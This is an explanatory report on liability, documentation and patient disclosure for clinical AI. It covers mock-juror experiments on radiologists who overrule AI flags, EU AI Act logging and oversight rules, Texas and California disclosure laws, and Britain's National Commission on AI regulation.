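The same group then tested whether it matters when the radiologist looks at the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which they published in March 2026. They told 282 people the stroke patient's story and explained that radiologists owe patients the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC (2026) interviewed Bernstein about what this choice of workflow means for radiologists.

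| Version of the brain-bleed case | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2025 | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 2025 | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | 2025 | About a third |
| AI flagged the bleed | 2025 | Nearly 75% |
| AI flagged it, and the radiologist read once | 2026 | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| AI flagged it, and the radiologist read before and after | 2026 | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

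Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for missing the same bleed when an AI had correctly flagged it. Bernstein thinks this may be because people "often fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic". But the jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look carefully. They would be wrong, though, to treat every flag as a strong warning. A jury hears about the one flag that the radiologist wrongly rejected, but not about the hundreds that the same radiologist rejected correctly.

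Information about error rates can help correct this. Bernstein reports that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. The one-third figure in the table comes from the version in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed and participants learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. It is less obvious why this information helped the radiologist. Participants may have become more tolerant of mistakes in general, or they may have seen a low error rate and concluded that a bleed the software missed must have been very hard to see.

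The share of AI flags that are false alarms is the relevant figure for judging a radiologist's decision to reject one. A hospital can calculate this share for its own patients only if it keeps the flags and follows up on what happened. Radiologists may therefore need stored flags to defend themselves, even if they fear the flags will be used against them.

The second reading reduced the share who sided with the patient by about 22 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State says people were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the counts give 41%. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the result for two readings was close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI. Participants seem to have accepted the first reading as evidence that the radiologist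 had made an independent effort, which largely cancelled the effect of the AI's flag.

However, the second reading did not help the patient in the story. A hospital that adopts this routine to reduce its legal risk should also check whether reading scans twice finds more bleeds, and whether the extra minutes delay treatment for other stroke patients. It would have to save the first reading too, because a real jury would want proof that the radiologist had read the scan twice, whereas the mock jurors were just told so.

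These participants read a short story online and answered without hearing from opposing lawyers, seeing the patient or debating with other jurors. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. The results may still matter outside court, because most malpractice cases end in settlements, and lawyers decide what to offer partly by guessing what a jury would do.

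Earlier work examined treatment instead of diagnosis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. The American experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject AI advice, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Many people had instead assumed that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following AI.

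They also note that some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts rather than jurors. An expert who knows how often these tools raise false alarms might give less weight to a single flag, although the expert would also know how the case ended.

Jurors' reactions could change how radiologists work. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both brain-bleed studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". A radiologist who accepts a doubtful flag to be safe may expose the patient to more scans and more anxiety. Lawsuits would add to automation bias, because even a radiologist confident that the AI was wrong would have a reason to agree with it.

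The brain-bleed experiments measured blame for the radiologist, which is different from trust. Someone could find the radiologist liable and still trust the hospital, or could blame the managers who set the workload rather than the radiologist.

### What professional bodies want in the chart

Professional bodies have begun to ask doctors to record their use of AI. The American Medical Association's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026) calls for a note in the medical record whenever AI directly affects patient care, access to care, medical decisions or the record itself. This would cover the missed bleed, a sepsis alert that prompted treatment and a note drafted by an AI scribe. But the policy does not specify what doctors should write, and it calls for documentation that does not add to their administrative burden.

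The American Medical Association argued in its November 2024 report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, that openness about AI can help doctors and patients find possible points of error, and can protect doctors by making it easier to establish whose fault an error was. Some people who commented on an earlier version objected that the disclosure rules would be too burdensome for hospitals, and that telling patients about AI might damage their relationship with their doctor. In response, the association limited disclosure to AI that directly affects decisions at the point of care.

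*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the British law firm Clyde & Co, recommends that clinicians who use a chatbot document why they used it, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Berz argues that doctors should record how they came to accept, modify or set aside an AI output. Berz's wording suits the missed bleed better because it covers disagreeing with the AI, which was the important decision in that case.

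An entry that followed this advice could still be short. For the missed bleed, it might read:

> The AI tool (name, version 4.2) flagged a possible bleed in the left temporal lobe on the 14:05 head CT. I had first read the scan without AI and seen no bleed. After opening the AI result, I checked the marked area, which is small and very dense with a sharp edge and looks like calcification. There was no earlier scan for comparison. I concluded that there was no bleed. I phoned the treating doctor at 14:12, before t-PA, to report the flag and my disagreement with it. The AI image and log are kept with this study.

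The phone call could help the patient more than the rest of the entry, because a treating doctor who learns of the disagreement before giving t-PA can still ask a second radiologist. In a stroke, though, any delay can also cause harm. The stated reason lets another radiologist check the judgement against the image. With the earlier scan missing, that judgement may have been less certain than it sounds. The version number would help an expert repeat the analysis.

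When the radiologist and the AI agree, one line in the record would be enough, and the software could fill in the tool's name and version and the time. The line should say that the radiologist read the scan first only if the radiologist saved an opinion before the system showed the AI's result.

Patients could receive a plainer version: "Software marked one area as a possible bleed. The radiologist checked it and thought it was a harmless calcium deposit." This version should also explain how to request another opinion, since American Medical Association policy says patients should be able to ask a licensed clinician for an additional review.

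### How much to keep

Writing down every disagreement would take a long time. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, researchers ran AI on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported, and it disagreed with the report on 5,289 of them. A radiologist supplied by the AI company judged 47 of these to be clinically relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35. Spending 30 seconds explaining each disagreement would have taken 44 hours, nearly all of it on cases where the report had missed nothing important.

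If radiologists had to write an explanation only when they disagreed with the AI, they would also have another reason to agree with it. A busy radiologist could save half a minute by accepting a doubtful flag. Asking for an explanation only when the flag could change urgent treatment, as with the stroke patient, would limit both problems.

In a proposal submitted to the American Medical Association in April 2026, a doctor recommended that doctors meet regularly, perhaps weekly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. In a hospital where a sepsis model scores every patient every 15 minutes, that could mean reviewing nearly everyone on the wards. It would be more realistic to review a random sample, along with every case where clinicians rejected an AI flag that later proved correct.

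James Flynn, a lawyer at the US firm Epstein Becker Green, warns that keeping too many records creates its own legal risk, and that "excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative" of the doctor's reasoning. His firm advises hospitals, which have an interest in limiting what opposing lawyers can find. But doctors fear lawsuits too. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Radiologist burnout* also notes that some institutions already keep AI findings permanently in their image archives. If a radiologist there left the AI's flag out of the chart, a court could still find the flag, but there would be no record of why the radiologist rejected it.

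Flynn's colleague Alaap Shah suggests a way to keep useful records without filling the chart. He separates content that a clinician has reviewed, which belongs in the medical record, from drafts and advice, which the hospital keeps under a retention policy, and from technical logs, which belong in a separate file. Applied to the missed bleed, the division might look like this:

| Record | What it would contain | Who would mainly use it |
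|---|---|---|
| Chart | The flag, the reason for rejecting it and the call to the treating doctor | Patient and clinicians |
| Retained drafts | The first reading and any unsigned versions of the report | Hospital reviewers |
| Technical log | Software version, confidence score, and when the scan and flag appeared on screen | Safety team and expert witnesses |

This is a good answer to the complaint about long notes. It also partly answers the complaint that nobody reads logs, since a log that has gone unread for a year can still be valuable after a patient is harmed. But it depends on where hospitals record a rejected flag. Flynn would include an AI output in the chart if it "materially informed" or documented a clinical decision. A hospital could argue that a flag the radiologist dismissed didn't inform the decision, and leave it in the technical log, where the patient would never see it.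 A better test would be whether the clinician considered the output, whatever they then decided.

Keeping records in a separate file does not shield them from a court either. A judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on nH Predict. But the patient's lawyer has to know the log exists, which is why the model entry mentions it. The hospital must also keep the log long enough for a claim to emerge, and European law sets a minimum period for some systems.

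### Software that records the options it considered

Most AI tools record only their final output, so even a complete log may not show which other options the software evaluated. Bao, Wu and colleagues built Decision2Care to address this (*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, 2026). The system works through a patient's case by answering multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, such as which test to order next, and gives a probability for every option. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions, such as ordering a test when its probability reaches 50%. The log stores each question, the patient information available at the time, all the probabilities and the rule applied.

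In one example, the system estimated an 89% chance of an inflamed gallbladder based on the patient's history, although surgeons had already removed the gallbladder. It estimated only a 5% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The embolism estimate was 45% after a scan of the abdomen and rose to 96% after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it in the log.

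Reviewers can also remove a test result and run the case again, which takes a few seconds. When Bao and colleagues left out two blood tests used to diagnose pancreatitis, accuracy for patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. Leaving out the imaging reports made no difference. Rerunning a case this way gives stronger evidence of what influenced the software than a written explanation does, because a language model's explanation can omit the findings that led to its decision. In the four cases where Decision2Care was confident but wrong, the researchers traced each decision to a single imaging report.

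The system diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions correctly, while three language-model agents scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. A hospital might therefore have to give up some accuracy to get the system's clearer log, although more than half of the gap between the system and the two best agents came from one disease.

Bao and colleagues used past records, so prospective trials are still needed to show how the system performs with new patients. Such trials should also test whether reviewers who have the log find more errors, and whether doctors who see the probabilities make better decisions. Even a perfect log of this kind would not explain why a doctor ignored the software. For the missed bleed, it could show that the AI estimated an 80% chance of bleeding, but the radiologist would still have to write down why they disagreed.

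### Who is liable now

England has no special law on AI liability for these cases. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that existing principles are sufficient. Many people disagree, including at least 77% of respondents in every group that answered a government call for evidence, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

The radiologist remains responsible for using reasonable care, and AI can't share the blame because it has no legal personality. Clyde & Co reports that professionals may be found negligent if they don't understand a tool well enough or fail to oversee its output. A radiologist could also be negligent for refusing, without a logical basis, to use AI that is good at finding tumours. Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to use or follow AI only if it is more accurate on average, an institution has endorsed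 it, and the doctor can understand its output in clinical terms.

The hospital is often the easier party for a patient to sue. An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence and also owes patients a duty it can't delegate. If a trust buys a faulty diagnostic tool, it can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it may be able to recover money from the developer afterwards. Clyde & Co advises trusts to secure this right in their purchase contracts.

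A patient may still lose if the AI was wrong but the clinician was reasonable to rely on it, because the defence will argue that nobody at the hospital was negligent. The patient may then have to bring a claim against the developer. Mandagere explains that a developer of scan-reading software may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. In the stroke case, the AI was right, so the developer would bear little blame. If the AI had missed the bleed too, the patient's lawyers would want to know what testing the developer did and what it told the hospital.

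Suing the developer without proving negligence is harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, but software alone does not clearly meet its definition of a product. Clyde & Co suggests a scanner with built-in AI might qualify while a chatbot might not. Two patients harmed by the same algorithm could therefore have different rights if one hospital bought it inside a machine and the other bought it as a download. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the definition.

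Some AI software keeps learning after its release. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, warned of a "justice gap" if courts decided that the AI's own behaviour broke the link between the developer's choices and the harm. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce compares AI to a child because the law does not usually treat a child's actions as breaking that link.

Doctors' organisations want others to bear more of the risk. The Medical Protection Society has warned ministers that doctors and the NHS could face claims over AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The American Medical Association expects US courts to settle most of these liability questions. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and that a hospital should be liable if it requires doctors to use a tool and this stops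 them from reducing the risk. Liability is a particular concern for radiologists because 71.3% of US malpractice claims in radiology involve diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

These organisations speak for their members, but their position has a fair argument behind it. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that buys accurate AI, reduces its doctors' job to checking the output and then gives them more patients. The doctors soon approve nearly everything. If a patient is harmed, the doctors may become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame that belongs partly to the clinic or the developer. A doctor in that position would need evidence of how many cases the clinic assigned that day and how long it allowed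 for each. Neither the chart nor the AI's log would normally contain this.

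## Laws that require logs, human oversight and disclosure

Courts consider missing records only after a patient has been harmed, but legislators can require the records in advance. The European Union has gone furthest in this. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, classes much medical AI as high-risk. Its rules for high-risk systems cover automatic logs, human oversight, notices to the people affected and, for some uses, a right to an explanation. The EU has postponed most of these rules, and even when they apply, they will give a patient whose radiologist used AI less than this list suggests.

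### What the AI Act would give a patient with a scan

The Act can classify an AI system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the job it does. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, and AI covered by these laws is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which in healthcare include sorting emergency patients by urgency, deciding who qualifies for public healthcare services, and assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance. Software that checks chest X-rays for a pneumothorax comes under Annex I as a medical device, but some of the rights most useful to patients apply only to the uses listed in Annex III.

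*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, would require the X-ray software to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the EU's official help service, the hospital would then have to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months might be long enough for a missed brain bleed, but it is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer can take two years to appear. The Act leaves a screening service to work out a suitable period itself, though the service could hardly argue that six months was enough.

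The hospital's duty covers only the logs it controls. Developers have a similar duty for the logs they control, but in radiology a separate platform supplier may hold the audit trail. The hospital would then need a contract that gives it access.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Act also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

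This comes close to defining meaningful oversight, but it leaves out time. A hospital could argue that a qualified radiologist with ten seconds per image meets every condition on the list, especially as Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A regulator might reply that "necessary support" includes a manageable workload, which the wording also allows.

Hospitals would also need evidence that the oversight exists. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person can decide, what should prompt them to step in, and whom they should alert. Many organisations also have a general record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows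 how to retrieve the logs.

The duty to monitor may protect patients more than the logs do. Hospitals must monitor how a high-risk system performs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the developer and the regulator. They must also report serious incidents immediately. A rule like this could have forced hospitals to act on a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases, if someone had measured its performance.

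The Act does not require the hospital to tell the X-ray patient about any of this, because the duty to inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system covers only the uses in Annex III. The patient could still use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to request their personal data from the hospital, which should include any stored AI result. But a patient who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to ask for its result.

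### Why a log does not contain the clinician's reasons

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help the developer monitor it after sale and the hospital monitor it in use. The Act doesn't specify exactly what data the logs should contain, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, so two compliant products could record very different things.

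A detailed log might show that version 4.2 of the software received a chest X-ray at 14:02, gave it a score of 0.81 for pneumothorax and displayed a marking at 14:05, and that the radiologist signed a normal report at 14:06. A safety team could use thousands of such entries to find a fault, such as scores that jump after an upgrade. This one entry would show that the radiologist's report contradicted the software's result, but not whether the radiologist had recognised the marked line as a harmless fold of skin or had never noticed the marking.

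Only the radiologist can supply that information, and the Act doesn't require anyone to ask for it. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Those logs must at least record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to include that person's reasons for accepting the match. The Act sets no minimum log contents for medical AI.

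Clinicians who are required to record their reasons might write only cursory ones, but without a record, a hospital that later has to explain a decision must rely on the clinician's memory.

### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. A patient whose X-ray was checked by detection software therefore has no right to an explanation under this article if the software is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

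A patient whom AI placed low in an emergency queue could have that right, as could someone refused a public healthcare service on the basis of an AI assessment. A system can also fall under both annexes, so a triage tool is not exempt from Article 86 just because it is also a medical device. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out how developers should certify systems that fall under both.

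X-ray software that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's list is harder to classify. A patient's lawyer could argue that this is emergency triage, because the order of the list affects who gets treatment first. The hospital could reply that the software sorts images and that a nurse had already triaged the patient. If the lawyer is correct, many more patients who get scans have a right to an explanation.

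Patients covered by Annex III can get an explanation only if the hospital made the decision "on the basis of" the AI's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The first condition could exclude a case like the missed brain bleed even if Annex III covered the software. The patient would want an explanation because the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, but the hospital could say that, because of this rejection, it did not base the decision on the output.

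A developer can also conclude that a system whose use is listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The developer must document that assessment and register the system, but patients would then lose the right to an explanation from the hospital.

The GDPR already provides a right to an explanation in some cases, and AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR right does not apply. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which would not normally include a report that a radiologist signed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could argue by analogy that a radiologist who accepts nearly every flag has left the decision to the software, but this would be difficult to prove from signed reports alone.

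The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it, and that explanations must be good enough to support a challenge. The nH Predict dispute supports this argument, since patients had to appeal without seeing the prediction.

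However, Article 86 would not always cover a similar tool in Europe. Annex III covers AI that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. It also covers AI used for risk assessment and pricing in private health insurance. A private insurer's use of AI to decide when to stop paying for a nursing home stay might not fit either description.

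### A timetable that keeps moving

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

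Article 86 of the Act, which gives the right to an explanation, was not postponed and formally took effect in August 2026. But it applies to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so it is doubtful that a patient could enforce the right before December 2027.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the Act's start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. If a developer sells one copy of a scan reader before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A hospital could buy that model in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may help patients in public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

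The exemption keeps useful products from being withdrawn over paperwork. It also gives developers a reason to put off major improvements, because a significant redesign would bring the system under the Act. Smaller updates can still change performance, and it may be hard to decide when a series of them amounts to a significant redesign.

Since February 2025, hospitals and other organisations that use AI have had a duty to address their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so hospitals must now help staff develop their knowledge but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training alone has not reliably protected doctors from wrong AI advice, so for automation bias, this change may matter less than whether hospitals measure how well their reviewers perform.

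### Whether medical devices should stay under the Act

The duties on medical AI could shrink further under the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which would revise the EU's medical device laws and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but hardly any of them apply to products in Section B. After the move, the high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Commission would have to take the AI Act into account when writing such acts, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains.

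Device makers support the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, their trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the maker to show that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. Extra assessments also cost money and can delay a useful product, which harms patients too.

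*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, opposed the move when the European Parliament considered including it in the Omnibus. It warned that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. It also rejected a proposal to remedy this by copying the AI Act's requirements into device law.

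The device makers' argument is strongest for checks before sale, where the two laws overlap most, and much weaker for what happens afterwards in a hospital. Device law mainly binds manufacturers, while Article 26 requires hospitals to appoint capable overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs. Removing those duties would reduce duplication only if another law also imposed them on hospitals.

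The EU's Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. These requirements include logs and human oversight by design, but not Articles 26 or 86. If the EU treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to build software that produces logs, but no AI rule would require hospitals to keep them.

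In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to leave medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe reported that the Parliament had wanted to put the AI requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, had prevailed. As a narrower concession, the final Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission can limit the rules on logging and oversight by design, but not the hospital duties in Article 26. This seems a better way to address duplication than moving devices out of the main duties altogether, because the Commission must first identify the equivalent protection.

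But the proposal to move them is still under consideration in the separate reform of device law, which Taylor Wessing expects to be the main forum for settling the overlap (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026). The Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, while device makers have an interest in reducing them. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

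### Texas and California

American patients depend more on state law, especially because the federal label for prediction tools is about to end. Two Texas laws require disclosure much more broadly than the AI Act does. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it to the state medical board's standards, and also requires them to tell their patients that they use it. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires healthcare providers to disclose the use of AI in a service or treatment by the day they first provide it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

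California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers written and spoken messages that generative AI produces about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills, or any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. A separate California law, SB 1120, deals with insurers' refusals of care.

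The table compares when patients must be told.

| What the AI does | EU AI Act, once fully in force | Texas laws | California AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a possible finding for a radiologist | No | Yes | No |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Yes, possibly afterwards | No |
| Drafts a clinical message that a doctor reviews | No | Probably | No |
| Answers a patient's clinical question without review | Yes, unless it is obvious | Probably | Yes |

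California's exemption gives clinics a reason to have a person read each message, which could catch some errors. But the law doesn't require clinics to show how carefully the person read it, and doctors in simulations have approved faulty drafts. Clinics also have a reason to count a quick glance as a review if they find that patients like messages less when told AI wrote them. The exemption would be easier to defend if it required clinics to record the draft, the changes and the reviewer's name.

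Texas's review requirement has a similar weakness, because a practitioner can comply without recording what the review found. HB 149 requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with AI, which doesn't describe a patient whose scan passes through detection software. Providers can give this notice through a web link, so a patient might formally receive it without seeing it.

Little is known about how well these laws work. The EU's high-risk duties have not begun, so their enforcement can't be assessed yet. In Texas, the attorney general enforces HB 149 and must give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Patients can't sue under that law themselves. Enforcement probably depends heavily on complaints, and patients who never received a notice are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

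Texas has used older law against a medical AI company. In September 2024 the attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' charts at several Texas hospitals, over allegations that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy to hospitals. The case did not cover what hospitals told patients.

A useful evaluation of the disclosure laws would test whether the notices inform patients, as well as count them. Researchers could ask patients leaving a Texas clinic whether AI was used in their care and compare the answers with the clinic's logs. If as many patients were unsure as in the national Pew survey, the notices would not be informing them.

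### Whether to tell patients every time

Most people say they want to know when a provider uses AI. Supporters of universal disclosure see telling them as a matter of respect. Patients may want to know that software helped read their scan even if they would not do anything differently, just as they may want to know that a trainee will take part in their operation.

Disclosure can give patients choices, such as asking the doctor to turn off an AI scribe. People can't seek an explanation or challenge an error if they don't know AI was involved. A rule without exceptions also stops hospitals from deciding for themselves which uses are too minor to mention. Exceptions can leave out a lot, as California's exemption for reviewed messages shows.

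The main objection is that people stop reading notices when they receive too many. A sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes would score a patient 384 times in a four-day stay. To avoid sending a notice for each score, hospitals would probably put one sentence in the admission papers saying that they may use AI. The sentence would apply to almost every patient, but none of them would learn from it what the AI had found. After a mistake, the hospital could still use the signed form as evidence that the patient knew AI might be used.

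Notices can also suggest that patients have a choice when they don't, for example when AI decides the order of an emergency queue. Some patients might refuse a helpful tool because the notice makes it sound experimental, even though nobody warns them about the other software used in their care. Even if very few patients refuse, as in the Swedish screening trial, a hospital can't tell whether the rest were content or had not read the notice.

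The objections to disclosure are strong for repeated general notices, but much weaker for specific information given when the patient can use it. A patient should hear about an AI scribe before it starts recording. A scan report could state what the AI marked and what the radiologist concluded, which would be more useful than a form signed beforehand. A hospital could disclose background scores that never affect a decision through a public list of its AI tools.

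Under this approach, someone would still have to decide which outputs affected a decision. Hospitals would have reason to define that narrowly, since each disclosure takes time and could prompt a complaint. A law could limit their discretion by requiring disclosure whenever clinicians considered an AI output in making an important decision, even if they rejected it. The patient with the missed brain bleed would then learn about the flag from the report, without having to sue.

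## Britain's National Commission and staged approval of medical AI

Great Britain regulates software with a medical purpose mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002; the EU's AI Act does not apply there. The regulations are based on the assumption that a product can be assessed once, before sale, and will then stay much the same. In September 2025 the MHRA, which enforces them, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework. The Commission's recommendations, published a year later, include giving new AI models something like a learner driver's licence, so that some patients could benefit early while hospitals watched closely for mistakes.

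The Commission could advise but had no legal powers. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is a hospital eye doctor who studies regulation, and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. Besides safety, the Commission was meant to support the government's ambition of making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world and to help attract investment, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). A body with that mission was unlikely to tell the NHS to slow down, but it did ask for stricter checks.

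The MHRA, which calls the Commission independent, supplied its secretariat, and the MHRA's chief executive chaired one of the four working groups. This is fairly ordinary for an advisory body, and the commissioners were unpaid, but several of their recommendations would give the MHRA more power.

### What patients, clinicians and companies told the Commission

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Three surveys had a total of 12,241 respondents, so most of these people presumably answered set questions without discussing regulation. The smaller exercises give a better idea of what people want from a regulator.

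The largest of these was an open call for evidence, which ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of companies thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. More health professionals thought the rules loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), but more of the organisations that employ them thought the rules restrictive (48%) than loose (38%). Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages can't be taken as the views of patients or companies in general.

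The two sides may be closer than they look. A company can face a long approval process each time it wants to improve a model, yet very little scrutiny of how the model performs after sale. The company would find the rules restrictive, while a patient who knew how little scrutiny followed the sale would call them loose. *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), from the health technology news outlet HTN, reports that 73% of respondents overall disagreed that the framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

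The Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, ran workshops with Ipsos in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. The final account gives the number of participants as 78, and an earlier one gave 75. They attended a series of three workshops, heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and argued about what a regulator should put first. The discussions produced five principles, of which the MHRA's announcement lists four:

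- Accuracy is the public's top priority.
- Human oversight is a critical condition for using AI.
- Regulation should be proportionate to the risk.
- AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

The first two principles, accuracy and human oversight, can conflict, as they did when arbitrators in NHS breast screening overruled correct AI flags. Someone who ranks accuracy first but also insists on human oversight would have to decide what to do when the human makes the result worse. The third principle is easier to apply. Participants wanted more scrutiny of risky tools, simpler approval routes for low-risk ones, and continued monitoring after approval.

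National Voices, a coalition of health charities, held online groups for people often left out of consultations: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed an AI scribe, a triage and booking system, and a diagnostic tool. The young people worried about AI that nobody had told them about. People with a learning disability wanted clear evidence of safety and drew "red lines" around high-stakes decisions. The carers wanted a way to stop a tool that was causing harm, and feared a two-tier service in which people who struggle with digital systems get worse care.

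These groups had only 26 participants, too few to show how common any of these views is. The participants cared more about who would answer for harm than about how the software worked, so a chart entry naming the person responsible might mean more to them than one giving the algorithm's sensitivity.

The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes what the Commission heard as a debate about how to use AI in healthcare, not whether to use it. This is a fair summary of the workshops, but it leaves out a consistent minority in one of the Commission's surveys who thought AI would never be safe enough.

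### Blame without control

The Commission also held two roundtables that covered liability. Eight organisations, mostly companies working in healthcare AI, met at the trade association techUK in February 2026. In March, 18 organisations, including law firms, doctors' defence bodies, universities and regulators, met at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. Both groups worried that clinicians could take the blame for systems they do not control, becoming what participants at techUK called "liability sinks".

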